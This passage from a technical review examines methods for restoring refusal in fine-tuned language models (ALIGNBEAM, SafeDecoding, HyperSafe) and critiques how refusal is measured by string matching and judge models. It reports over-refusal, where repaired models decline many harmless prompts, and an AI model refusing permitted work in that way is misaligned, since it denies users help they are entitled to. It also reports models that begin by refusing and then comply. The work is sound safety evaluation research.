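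Suppose the helper gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and the main model gives it 0.1. With the default α = 0.5, the mixed value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If the helper gives "Sure" 0.1 and the main model gives it 0.5, its mixed value is 0.30. If these were the only two tokens left, rescaling would give 0.54 for "Sorry" and 0.46 for "Sure". "Sorry" is now more likely, although the main model alone gave "Sure" five times the probability of "Sorry".

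The mixing rule is SafeDecoding's formula with α between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of α, the helper also limits which tokens can be chosen, because any token outside its top 50 is excluded even if the main model assigns it a high probability.

ALIGNBEAM, the newer method, did better than SafeDecoding in a test where the main model and the helper shared a vocabulary. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Base and the helper was its aligned version. The not-harmful rate on HarmBench's direct requests was 47.3% with no defence, 87.4% with SafeDecoding and 98.2% with ALIGNBEAM.

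### What it restored

Chawla and colleagues tested five main models with the same helper. Three were specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, were pre-trained models, so any gain there is refusal added and not refusal restored. None was a merge of several models. The table gives refusal rates by string match, before and after:

| Main model | AdvBench | HarmBench, direct requests | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak |
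|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 18.0% → 63.2% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 55.2% → 65.7% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 13.2% → 45.0% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 10.9% → 61.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 39.5% → 63.4% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

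Refusal rose sharply on plainly worded requests. Judges gave the unmodified models much higher scores than string match did, partly because the judges rated garbled answers as safe.

The gains on WildJailbreak were small, only 6.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to disguised requests whose harmful part emerges after the mixed tokens. But DeepSeek-Math had 20 mixed tokens instead of six and still gained only 3.5 points. A more likely cause is that the helper often fails to detect disguised requests. Applying ALIGNBEAM to the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its judge-assigned safety score on WildJailbreak from 62.2% to 52.0%, which suggests that the weaker helper was overriding the model's better choices.

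For the finance model, refusal on WildJailbreak fell by 9.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the helper refusing in words that the phrase list does not contain. That can't fully explain the drop, because the judge's score also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

### Which part does the work

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, with α raised to 0.85. Both columns show refusals by string match:

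| Setting | AdvBench | Harmless prompts from OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Candidate selection alone, no mixing | 30.4% | 14.7% |
| 3 mixed tokens | 92.7% | 22.7% |
| 6 mixed tokens | 93.5% | 22.8% |
| 20 mixed tokens | 97.3% | 32.4% |

Three tokens produced nearly all of the gain, as expected from the work on openings. Going from six to 20 tokens added 3.8 points on harmful prompts and 9.6 on harmless ones.

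Removing the judge raised the refusal rate on AdvBench slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%. The judge mainly reduced over-refusal.

To measure how much the helper's alignment matters, the researchers replaced the helper with the pre-trained version of the same Qwen model. Refusal fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 52.1% on HarmBench's direct requests. They conclude that alignment contributes about 25 points and that candidate selection explains the rest. The second conclusion conflicts with their own table, where selection alone reached only 30.4% on AdvBench.

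The remaining 39 points must come mostly from mixing with the pre-trained Qwen, which may already refuse fairly often. Another pre-trained Qwen, the 8B model in the main experiment, refused 91.9% of AdvBench before any intervention. The main experiments also give the helper a short safety prompt, which could make even a pre-trained model more likely to refuse. A helper that never refuses would be a better control, and it would probably show that the helper's refusals account for more than 25 points.

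A helper's quality matters as well as its willingness to refuse. With a helper of only 0.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 70.7% of HarmBench's direct harmful requests and 62.8% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. With a helper of seven billion weights, it refused more of the harmful requests (94.6%) and fewer of the harmless prompts (41.1%).

### Openings that do not hold

A model can start by refusing and then give the harmful answer. DeepSeek-Math often did this with six mixed tokens, so Chawla and colleagues raised the number to 20. That reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the refusal rates above may count some of these answers as refusals.

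ALIGNBEAM's second safeguard is a limit on length. If a candidate opens with a stock refusal phrase, the main model can add at most 20 tokens more than the number of mixed tokens, or 26 by default. The researchers added the limit because pre-trained models tend to ramble after refusing, and it also leaves less room for a harmful continuation.

Fine-tuning on harmful data can make the opening of a response an even less reliable sign of what follows. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen coding model on harmful code examples and sent it 110 HarmBench requests. For 32 of them, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was at least 0.9. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. A method that fixes only the first tokens would do little for such a model.

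Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a different problem, because whether they refuse may be settled before the answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), one model almost always complied when its reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, but always refused when it began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. A helper would therefore probably have to intervene at the start of the reasoning, which Chawla and colleagues did not test.

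### What it costs

The clearest drawback is that answers take longer. On Llama-3.1-8B, an answer took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3, mostly because the model generates three complete answers and discards two. A faster setting, with one candidate and three mixed tokens, takes about twice the normal time and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

Chawla and colleagues report that over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 5.6% to 40.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 40.0% probably overstates the problem, because they used 450 prompts, the size of the full test, which includes 200 unsafe prompts that *XSTest* (2023) adds for contrast. A model that refused all the unsafe prompts and no others would refuse 44.4% of the full test. Another run with the same main settings gave 24.4%, so the figure is also unstable.

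Tests with only harmless prompts measure over-refusal more clearly. The refusal rate at least doubled, rising from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench's hard prompts and from 10% to 26% on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

Task scores barely changed. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.0% to 76.6%. But these results come from a setup with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the helper, so they don't show how the safer setting would affect scores on the same questions.

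### Simpler alternatives

Three simpler defences provide a useful comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. One adds a safety prompt. Another forces the answer to begin with "I cannot comply with that request because". The last uses Llama Guard to block harmful prompts. All figures are refusals by string match:

| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench, direct requests | SORRY-Bench | Harmless: OR-Bench | Harmless: JailbreakBench |
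|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10% |
| Safety prompt | 15.6% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10% |
| Forced opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26% |

The safety prompt had almost no effect, but this model has not been trained to follow instructions. The Dolphin models, which were trained to follow instructions, became easier to repair when given standing instructions to refuse. A safety prompt may therefore work better on a merge of chat models.

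On this model, forcing the answer to open with a fixed sentence did slightly better on every harmful set than ALIGNBEAM, which uses a second model. The forced opening caused slightly more over-refusal but took about half as long. For both methods, a judge rated 91.6% of responses to HarmBench's direct requests as not harmful.

The forced opening sentence contains "I cannot", which is on the phrase list, so if every answer began with that sentence and the scoring included it, every answer would count as a refusal. The refusal rates on harmless prompts were only 23.7% and 29%, so either the scoring left the sentence out or the program did not always add it. Users who saw the sentence before every answer would find many of the harmless answers confusing, so the over-refusal figures may make this defence look more practical than it is.

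Llama Guard blocked more harmful requests than any other method tested, but also more harmless ones. ALIGNBEAM is a reasonable choice for an operator who wants fewer false refusals and can accept missing about a fifth of HarmBench's direct requests.

### HyperSafe

A program can determine in advance whether the model should answer at all, instead of steering the answer. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network to a fine-tuned model whose weights stay fixed. The side network takes the model's internal activations for a prompt and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or more, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

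Unlike Llama Guard, the side network is made for one particular model. A *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network, generates it in three steps:

1. Run 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field through the fine-tuned model.
2. Average the activations in each layer to get a "fingerprint" of the model.
3. Feed the fingerprint to the hypernetwork, which produces the side network's weights in one pass.

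This takes less than a minute, and the side network adds only 3–4% to the number of weights. Most of the computation happens earlier. For each base model, the researchers fine-tuned copies on 22 datasets and trained a side network for each copy, using about 7,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. They then trained the hypernetwork on 18 of these pairs and tested it on the other four. They repeated this for three splits, which gave 12 test models for each base.

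The table averages the 12 models. The harm columns give the share of answers judged harmful:

| Base model | Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Aligned | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 47.7% |
| | Fine-tuned | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 69.3% |
| | With HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Aligned | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 53.4% |
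| | Fine-tuned | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| | With HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 72.8% |

The repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the aligned originals, so HyperSafe acts as a new, stricter filter and doesn't just restore the original refusals. It is hard to tell how strict this filter is, because Aliev and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that look harmful.

HyperSafe does not affect the prompts it lets through, so a drop in task accuracy should come almost entirely from false refusals. The average drop was under one point. On a news-sorting task with Llama-3-8B, however, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which implies that the filter blocked at least 3.5% of the articles. It may have classified reports of war and crime as harmful.

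It is also unclear how much tailoring the side network to each model matters. A side network generated for one fine-tuned model worked just as well on another version trained on the same data by a different method, with at most 0.1% of answers harmful. Comparing the tailored networks with a single one shared by all fine-tunes of a base model would show whether the hypernetwork is necessary.

### When to use these methods on a merged model

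Neither study tested a model merged from several parents. Aliev and colleagues use "merged" to mean that they folded each LoRA update into the original weights. The case for using these methods on models with several parents therefore depends on what the methods require rather than on test results.

ALIGNBEAM requires the least knowledge of the merged model. RESTA, SafeMERGE and SPECTRA all need an aligned model with the same architecture, and usually the same ancestor. ALIGNBEAM can use any aligned chat model, so it suits a merge whose parents are unknown or never had safety training. It also suits a merge whose loss of refusal does not follow any known direction, which is where projection failed. Because ALIGNBEAM does not change the weights, an operator can adjust α or turn the helper off without rebuilding the model.

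HyperSafe takes more work because someone must first train a hypernetwork on many fine-tunes of the same base model. That could be worthwhile for a company with dozens of variants of one base. A merge of those variants might have a fingerprint similar enough for the hypernetwork to handle, but merging in a model from outside the group is riskier.

A weight edit is the better choice when a matching aligned model is available and the merged model will answer many requests, because the edit adds no computation to each answer. It is also the only one of these options that stays with the weights when someone publishes them. Anyone who downloads a merged model can run it without the helper or the side network, so those two methods protect only a service whose operator controls how the model runs.

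## What string matching counts as a refusal

String matching requires someone to choose which phrases count as a refusal, where in an answer they may occur, and how to treat empty answers. These choices can move a reported refusal rate by tens of percentage points.

### The rule and its settings

Let P be the list of phrases and let y₁, …, y_N be a model's answers to N prompts. The string-match rate is

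$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some phrase in } P \text{ occurs in the first } k \text{ characters of } y_i\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If k is at least the length of the longest answer, a phrase counts wherever it occurs.

For the ALIGNBEAM results, Chawla and colleagues searched for 22 phrases anywhere in the answer, ignoring case. Seven of the phrases are redundant because they contain a shorter phrase on the list. "I'm sorry" and "I am sorry" contain "sorry", and five others, such as "I cannot assist", contain "I cannot". Of the remaining 15, some, such as "I am not allowed to", rarely occur outside a refusal, but "sorry", "I do not", "illegal" and "harmful" also appear in many kinds of helpful answers.

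Nguyen and colleagues use longer patterns than ALIGNBEAM. Their list has "your request is harmful" instead of just "harmful", so a passing mention of harm does not count as a refusal. It also covers explicit declining ("I must decline") and appeals to safety ("for safety reasons"). Longer patterns produce fewer false matches but miss more refusals, and Nguyen and colleagues say their list is not comprehensive.

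The next table applies ALIGNBEAM's list to invented answers to the earlier request for a letter to frighten a neighbour. The last column uses the same list but searches only the first 150 characters:

| Answer | Refusal? | Match anywhere | Match in first 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't write that letter." | Yes | No | No |
| "I cannot write that letter." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 characters about quarrels between neighbours, then "so I will not write it" | Yes | Yes | No |
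| "I'm sorry your neighbour is so loud. Here is your letter: …" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "This may be illegal where you live. Here is your letter: …" | No | Yes | Yes |
| (an empty reply) | No | No | No |

Three of the six answers are refusals. Searching the whole answer for refusal strings gives four. Searching only the first 150 characters gives three, the correct total, but mislabels four of the six answers. A plausible overall refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a matching rule works.

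Matching refusal phrases only near the start of a response keeps a long, helpful answer from counting as a refusal because of one word near the end, but it misses refusals that come late. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), models learned from examples that gave the reasons first and declined in the last sentence. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way complied with 2% of AdvBench prompts, the same share as a version trained to decline in the first sentence. A rule that checks only the opening could give these two models very different refusal rates.

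The maximum answer length also limits where string match can find a refusal. Chawla and colleagues stopped every answer in their safety tests after 150 tokens. If a long preamble kept a model from declining within that limit, string match recorded no refusal.

The refusal rate depends on how researchers treat empty answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers contain a listed phrase and another 20 are empty. The rate is 40% if the empty answers only stay in the total, 50% if the researchers drop them, and 60% if they treat them as safe and count them with the refusals.

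Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found this problem when they audited their own earlier experiments on models that read images as well as text. Their old rule called an answer safe if it contained a refusal word or if it contained no harmful word, so empty answers passed. Three Qwen models had returned empty answers to harmless questions because the prompts lacked the models' usual chat template. The researchers could repeat those runs. But the tests on harmful prompts had used the same format, and nobody had kept the answers or a count of the empty ones, so there is no way to tell how much of the three models' 90–100% scores on those tests came from empty answers.

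### Refusals that the list misses

The most extreme disagreement between string match and a judge comes from a change of helper in ALIGNBEAM. In place of the usual Qwen model, Chawla and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B as the main model in both cases. These are the AdvBench results:

| Measure | No helper | Qwen helper | Llama helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by string match | 17.5% | 94.4% | 7.1% |
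| Not harmful, according to the judge | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

With the Llama helper, the model refused less often by string match than it did with no helper, but it was the safest of the three models by the judge's verdict. The two measures differ by 92.5 percentage points, so at least 92.5% of the answers must have contained no listed phrase and still counted as harmless.

Chawla and colleagues explain that the Llama helper declines politely, in words that are not on the list. The cause may be more specific, judging by the printed list, which includes "I cannot" but not "I can't". If the helper usually starts its refusals with the contraction, the rule would miss nearly all of them. Searching the saved answers again with "I can't" added to the list would test this in minutes.

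In the same paper, Chawla and colleagues also report what appears to be the same experiment twice, with the Qwen helper applied to the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The string-match rate on AdvBench is 35.6% in one table and 99.0% in the other, and the rates on XSTest are 18.0% and 50.9%. A model that refused only the unsafe prompts in the full XSTest would score 44.4%. This model should refuse most of those prompts, since 99.6% of its AdvBench answers were harmless, so 18.0% is implausibly low. A different phrase list in one of the runs could explain the discrepancy, but so could an unreported difference in the set-up.

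Missed refusals also make the measured over-refusal rate too low. String match found refusals of 14.0% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts with the Llama helper, compared with 22.3% with the Qwen helper. If the list missed most of the Llama helper's refusals of harmful prompts, it probably missed many of its refusals of harmless ones too, so an operator who chose that helper for its lower rate might be relying on an underestimate.

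Smaller changes can have a similar effect. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the Qwen helper's two-line safety prompt with one of 45 lines, the judge's score on HarmBench's direct requests stayed at 91.6%, but the string-match score fell from 80.2% to 66.5%. The longer prompt seems to have changed how the model declined without changing how often it gave a harmful answer.

### Answers that only sound like refusals

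The opposite error is counting an ordinary answer as a refusal. Nutfullin and colleagues found thousands of these errors in their archive, and the defences under test caused most of them.

Eight models, each in seven configurations, gave 500 answers per configuration to harmless questions about images, or 28,000 answers in all. Some configurations put a "rationale" prompt before the question, instructing the model to consider first whether the request was harmful, illegal or unethical. Models often did this in the answer itself, stating that the request was none of these things and then answering it. The old refusal list contained the words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical" on their own, so an answer could count as a refusal because it said the request was not harmful.

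The old rule flagged 7,532 of the 28,000 answers. To find out how many were real refusals, the researchers built an estimate in four steps:

1. Count the direct system refusals, of which there were 31. Only four of them contained a keyword.
2. Set aside answers with fewer than ten characters, not counting spaces, as garbage.
3. Have a judge, a model from the Claude Haiku family, label each of the other 7,528 flagged answers as a refusal, an answer or garbage.
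4. Have the same judge label every tenth unflagged answer, 2,016 in total, and scale up the result.

For each combination of model and configuration, the estimated refusal rate is

$$\widehat{RR} = \frac{R_D + R_C + (f/n)\,A}{\widehat{D}}$$

where R_D is the number of direct refusals, R_C the number that the judge found among the flagged answers, and f the number it found in a sample of n from the A unflagged answers. D̂ is the estimated number of answers that are not garbage. Over the whole set this gives about 138 refusals, or 0.52%. The keyword rule had produced about 55 times as many.

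The figure of 138 is much less certain than the conclusion that most flags were false. Each refusal in the sample of unflagged answers represents about ten, so a few labels can shift the estimate. When the judge labelled 580 answers twice, the two labels matched 95.3% of the time, but agreement on the rare refusals was only 18.2%. The highest estimated rate for any combination was 3.24%, but other ways of settling the conflicting labels lowered it to as little as 0.4%.

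None of this affects the flagged answers much, because the judge read all of them except the four direct refusals. It labelled 7,376 as ordinary answers, which is 98% of the flags. Nutfullin and colleagues argue that a judge with 95.3% agreement is unlikely to have missed thousands of refusals. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so the wording of the answers is better evidence. Of these 7,376 answers, 6,648 came from configurations with the rationale prompt, and 96.2% of those matched that prompt's fixed wording.

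The error therefore varied with the defence. Three of the seven configurations appear to have included the rationale prompt. If so, the rule wrongly flagged about 55% of answers in those three and under 5% in the other four. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one by this rule would mostly measure how much the defence makes the model talk about harm.

The same problem may affect the archive's results on harmful prompts. Adding the rationale prompt and a second safety prompt raised the keyword score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set. The models may have become safer or may only have repeated more of the listed words, and it's impossible to tell which without their answers.

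Nutfullin and colleagues propose three levels of evidence to prevent such overreach. Each level requires the ones above it in the table:

| Level | What the researchers must establish | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Input-valid | The model received the intended prompt and defence | A check on how the run went |
| Output-bound | They saved the answer the user would see, with its prompt and settings | A comparison of scores that others can reconstruct |
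| Construct-validated | The scoring rule agrees reliably with an independent judgement of what the answers mean | A claim about refusal or safety |

Three of their seven sets of harmful prompts failed at the first level. In one, all 2,000 prompts were supposed to have images, but only 360 did, and the program could send the rest as text without reporting an error. The other four sets passed the first level but failed the second because only their total scores remain. The harmless questions passed the second level but not the third, because the estimate depends on one judge whose refusal labels were unstable. By the researchers' own standard, 0.52% is not a validated refusal rate. A restored model's string-match rate would pass the third level only if someone had checked the phrase list against that model's answers.

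The same error can occur in models that reason in writing, even when no defence is applied. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a Llama model trained on written reasoning was asked for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The model reasoned that this was "not harmful or disallowed" and wrote the posts. Matching against ALIGNBEAM's list would count this answer as a refusal because its reasoning contains "harmful". Removing the reasoning before the search avoids the problem, and Nguyen and colleagues did this for two of their models in one experiment.

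### Refusals that turn into compliance

Some answers contain a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. String matching counts them as refusals because nothing later in the answer can cancel a match. Searching more or less of the text does not help, because a rule would have to recognise the harmful content to detect the reversal.

Nutfullin and colleagues' old keyword rule checked for signs of harmful help, but counted any answer that also contained a refusal word as safe. In a non-random set of 246 answers to harmful prompts, the judge labeled 43 harmful, and the keyword rule had counted 13 of those as safe.

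In tests by Chawla and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. String match counted 30 refusals, but the judge, Llama Guard 3, rated only 11 answers as not harmful, so at least 19 answers contained a listed phrase and were still rated harmful. Some of these may have begun with a real refusal, while others may only have included a warning that the act was illegal. They report the same pattern in SORRY-Bench's fraud and privacy topics.

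The string-match rate can be close to the not-harmful rate even when string matching makes this error. On WildJailbreak, the unmodified finance model had a string-match rate of 42.7% and a not-harmful rate of 43.2%, but Chawla and colleagues suggest that many of the string matches came from cautionary remarks in answers that complied. If those answers were harmful, about as many harmless answers must have contained no listed phrase, so the two errors cancelled out.

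The overstatement matters most for repairs that change the opening of an answer, such as SafeDecoding and ALIGNBEAM, because they insert the phrases that string match looks for. Both methods have produced answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Suppose such a repair makes 90 of 100 answers begin with "I cannot", but 12 of those 90 then comply. String match gives a refusal rate of 90%, while the true rate is 78%.

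Chawla and colleagues call string match conservative and treat its gains as a lower bound on the true gain in safety. That holds when the main error is missed refusals, but not for models that refuse and then comply, where they acknowledge that string match overestimates safety.

### The case for string matching

String matching takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see which phrase triggered a label. A judge may label the same response differently between runs, or use a definition of harm that its users don't share. When two versions of a model refuse in the same words, a fixed list of phrases can compare them well.

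String-match labels also agree with human labels fairly often. Joad and colleagues collected a model's answers to the 450 XSTest prompts, and three of the researchers labelled each answer as a refusal or not. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, string match gave the same label 90.0% of the time and the WildGuard classifier 96.3%.

Two methods can agree often by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

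$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, if chance would give 50% agreement, an observed 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. The reported kappa was 0.80 for string match and 0.93 for WildGuard.

These figures leave out the 49 answers that the annotators disagreed about, which were probably the hardest. On all 450, string match agreed with the individual annotators 84–88% of the time, WildGuard 88–95%, and the annotators with each other 90–95%. One disputed answer said "I can't give you specific pest control advice" and then offered general information about bed bugs. Since the annotators disagreed about whether that is a refusal, no list of phrases can settle it.

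Agreement of 90% is enough to detect a large change in refusal, but not a change of a few points, because the measured rate would be off by ten points if all the errors ran in one direction. The 90% figure also applies only to answers worded like those in the test. It can't be assumed to hold for a model whose usual refusal is missing from the list, as the 7.1% for the Llama helper shows.

Nguyen and colleagues defend string match for one purpose, measuring over-refusal. They used Llama Guard 3 to decide whether answers to harmful prompts were harmful, but a harm classifier cannot show whether a model refused a harmless prompt. If a model refuses to say where to buy a can of Coke, the classifier will label the refusal safe because the text is harmless.

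They compared the two methods on four versions of Gemma-2-9B, using XSTest's 250 harmless prompts:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal by string match | Over-refusal by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 31.6% | 0.8% |

Llama Guard missed nearly all the over-refusal in the second and fourth rows. Nguyen and colleagues think Llama Guard did better than string match on the pre-trained model, which does not refuse in standard phrases. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard flagged eight of that model's 250 answers because it judged their content unsafe, not because it recognized them as refusals.

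The comparison is a good argument against using a harm classifier to measure over-refusal. It does not show that string match is the best alternative, because WildGuard can label refusals directly and did better in Joad and colleagues' test. String match is still more defensible for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, because a model that declines a harmless request and then answers it causes some annoyance but no harm.

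### When a repair changes the wording

A restored model may refuse in different words from the model it replaces. String match then measures two changes at once. Let R be the true refusal rate, d the share of real refusals that contain a listed phrase, and f the share of other answers that contain one. The string-match rate is

$$s = dR + f(1-R)$$

If d and f are the same before and after a repair, the measured gain is (d − f) times the true gain. If d is also greater than f, the measured gain has the right sign but is too small, so string match is conservative.

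If the repair changes d, the comparison can go wrong in either direction. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful prompts both before and after a repair, and f is 0. If d, the share of refusals with a listed phrase, rises from 40% to 90%, the string-match rate rises from 20% to 45%, even though the repair has only taught the model to use a stock phrase when it refuses. The Llama helper had the opposite effect, and the string-match rate fell while the answers became safer. The rationale prompt in Nutfullin and colleagues' audit raised f.

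A low string-match rate does not always distort the measured gain. On 900 harmful medical prompts, ALIGNBEAM raised the medical model's string-match rate from 15.3% to 34.4% and its not-harmful rate from 77.3% to 96.8%. Both rates rose by about 19 points, although the string-match rate stayed about 62 points lower. Researchers have to use both measures to know whether the gains agree.

Kim and Kim's experiments show how far the wording of refusals can change while compliance with harmful prompts stays almost the same. They trained four pre-trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Each safe response originally had two parts, a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and a rationale that explained the problem. The researchers then moved, varied or removed the statement. A judge model, not string match, scored the answers.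 These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safe responses in the training data | Complied with AdvBench | Complied with harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 39% |
| Statement in 15 different wordings, with rationale | 2% | 55% |
| Rationale, then statement | 2% | 60% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 71% |

On a second set of harmful prompts, compliance was 2% with the statement first and 6% with the rationale only, so the loss of safety was small but not always zero.

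When a user asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on rationales replied that this was highly illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for problems with the home, without explicitly declining. Under the definition used here, that is closer to a deflection than a refusal, although Kim and Kim count it as a refusal. ALIGNBEAM's list would count it too, because the reply contains the word "illegal". Nguyen and colleagues' longer patterns probably would not. ALIGNBEAM's list might therefore show little change between the first and last rows of the table, while Nguyen and colleagues' patterns might show a sharp drop in refusals.

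String match could exaggerate the improvement on harmless prompts. The model trained only on rationales complied far more often by the judge's scoring, which is a real gain. But its remaining false refusals probably also lack the stock statement, so a phrase list would miss some of them. Kim and Kim did not score their answers by string match, so the size of both effects is unknown.

Their results also suggest that the stock statement causes over-refusal. When they added it only to training responses for requests containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal", the model complied less often with harmless prompts containing that word. Its compliance with most of the others changed much less. A repair that trains a model to use a fixed refusal phrase could therefore make its refusals easier to detect but also lead it to refuse more harmless requests.

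Steering with a refusal direction can change the wording too. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to derive a safety direction, keeping the topics but asking for things the model cannot do. Gemma-2-9B still refused nearly all 50 harmful prompts when steered with the new direction, but the number of refusals that cited the model's nature or abilities rose from 6 to 26. Before steering, the model answered a prompt about human taxidermy by saying that it could not provide the procedures and that the practice was illegal. After steering, it said that as an AI it had no personal experiences. ALIGNBEAM's list contains "as an AI", but a list built only from the original model's refusals might not.

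Researchers can correct for such changes if they label a sample of answers by hand, both before and after the repair. The samples give estimates of d and f for each version, and the true refusal rate follows from

$$R = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

In the earlier example, this gives 20%/0.4 = 50% before the repair and 45%/0.9 = 50% after it, so the apparent gain disappears. The correction is reliable only when d is well above f. If the list catches only 7% of real refusals and also matches 5% of other answers, the formula divides by 0.02, and an error of one point in s becomes an error of 50 points in R, so the phrase list needs replacing.

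## What judges measure and how often they err

A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but only if it is prompted to look for one. Most judges used on restored models assess something else, usually whether a text is harmful. Judges also make mistakes, and repairing a model can change how often they do.

### Five questions about the same answer

Several judges come up repeatedly in work on refusal. Llama Guard checks an answer against a list of hazard categories. The HarmBench classifier decides whether the answer carries out the specific behaviour in the prompt, and SORRY-Bench's judge decides whether it fulfils the request. WildGuard separately labels harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Judges the Judges?*).

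StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks, grades how useful an answer would be to a wrongdoer. A judge model notes whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

The table shows what each definition implies for three invented replies to the request for a letter to frighten a neighbour, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

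| Judge | Question | "I won't write a letter meant to frighten someone." | "Frightening people is wrong. Here is your letter: …" | "Sure! Dear neighbour, boo." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Is it harmful? | No | Yes | No |
| HarmBench classifier | Does it carry out the behaviour? | No | Yes | No |
| SORRY-Bench judge | Does it fulfil the request? | No | Yes | No |
| StrongREJECT | How useful is it to a wrongdoer? | 0 | Up to 1 | About 0 |
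| WildGuard's refusal label | Is it a refusal? | Yes | No | No |

Only WildGuard's refusal label separates the refusal from the useless letter. The other four judges treat them alike because neither would help anyone frighten a neighbour. A lenient judge might count the useless letter as carrying out the request, so the verdict also depends on how useful a judge requires a response to be.

### Harmlessness reported as refusal

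Chhabra and colleagues present SPECTRA as a method for restoring refusal, but they used the HarmBench classifier for most of their tests. They counted an answer as a successful attack if the classifier found the harmful behaviour, and as a refusal if it did not. A deflection, a useless letter and a plain refusal would all count as refusals. For AdvBench, the paper also defines attack success as the absence of refusal patterns, which sounds like string match, so it is unclear which rule produced the near-zero attack success rates there.

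Abu Shairah and colleagues similarly counted an answer as a refusal in their evaluation of ROSI if Llama Guard 3 did not flag it. Their perfect score for the repaired Llama-3.1-8B therefore means that Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 550 answers.

A not-harmful rate also includes deflections, harmless attempts and incoherent output, so the refusal rate could be anything from zero up to that figure. The repaired finance version of Gemma, for example, gave harmful answers to 10 of 142 finance prompts, a not-harmful rate of 93%. How many of the other 132 answers were refusals can't be determined from the classifier's verdicts alone. The model kept most of its scores on ordinary tasks, so a general breakdown is unlikely, but it could have deflected many of the harmful requests or answered them badly.

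This may not be a serious flaw for an operator who only wants to prevent harm. Some newer training methods reward safe partial answers over refusals. But a claim about refusal needs evidence of refusal, especially when the method is supposed to work by strengthening a refusal direction. A model that is harmless only because it answers badly may also become dangerous again when someone improves its skills.

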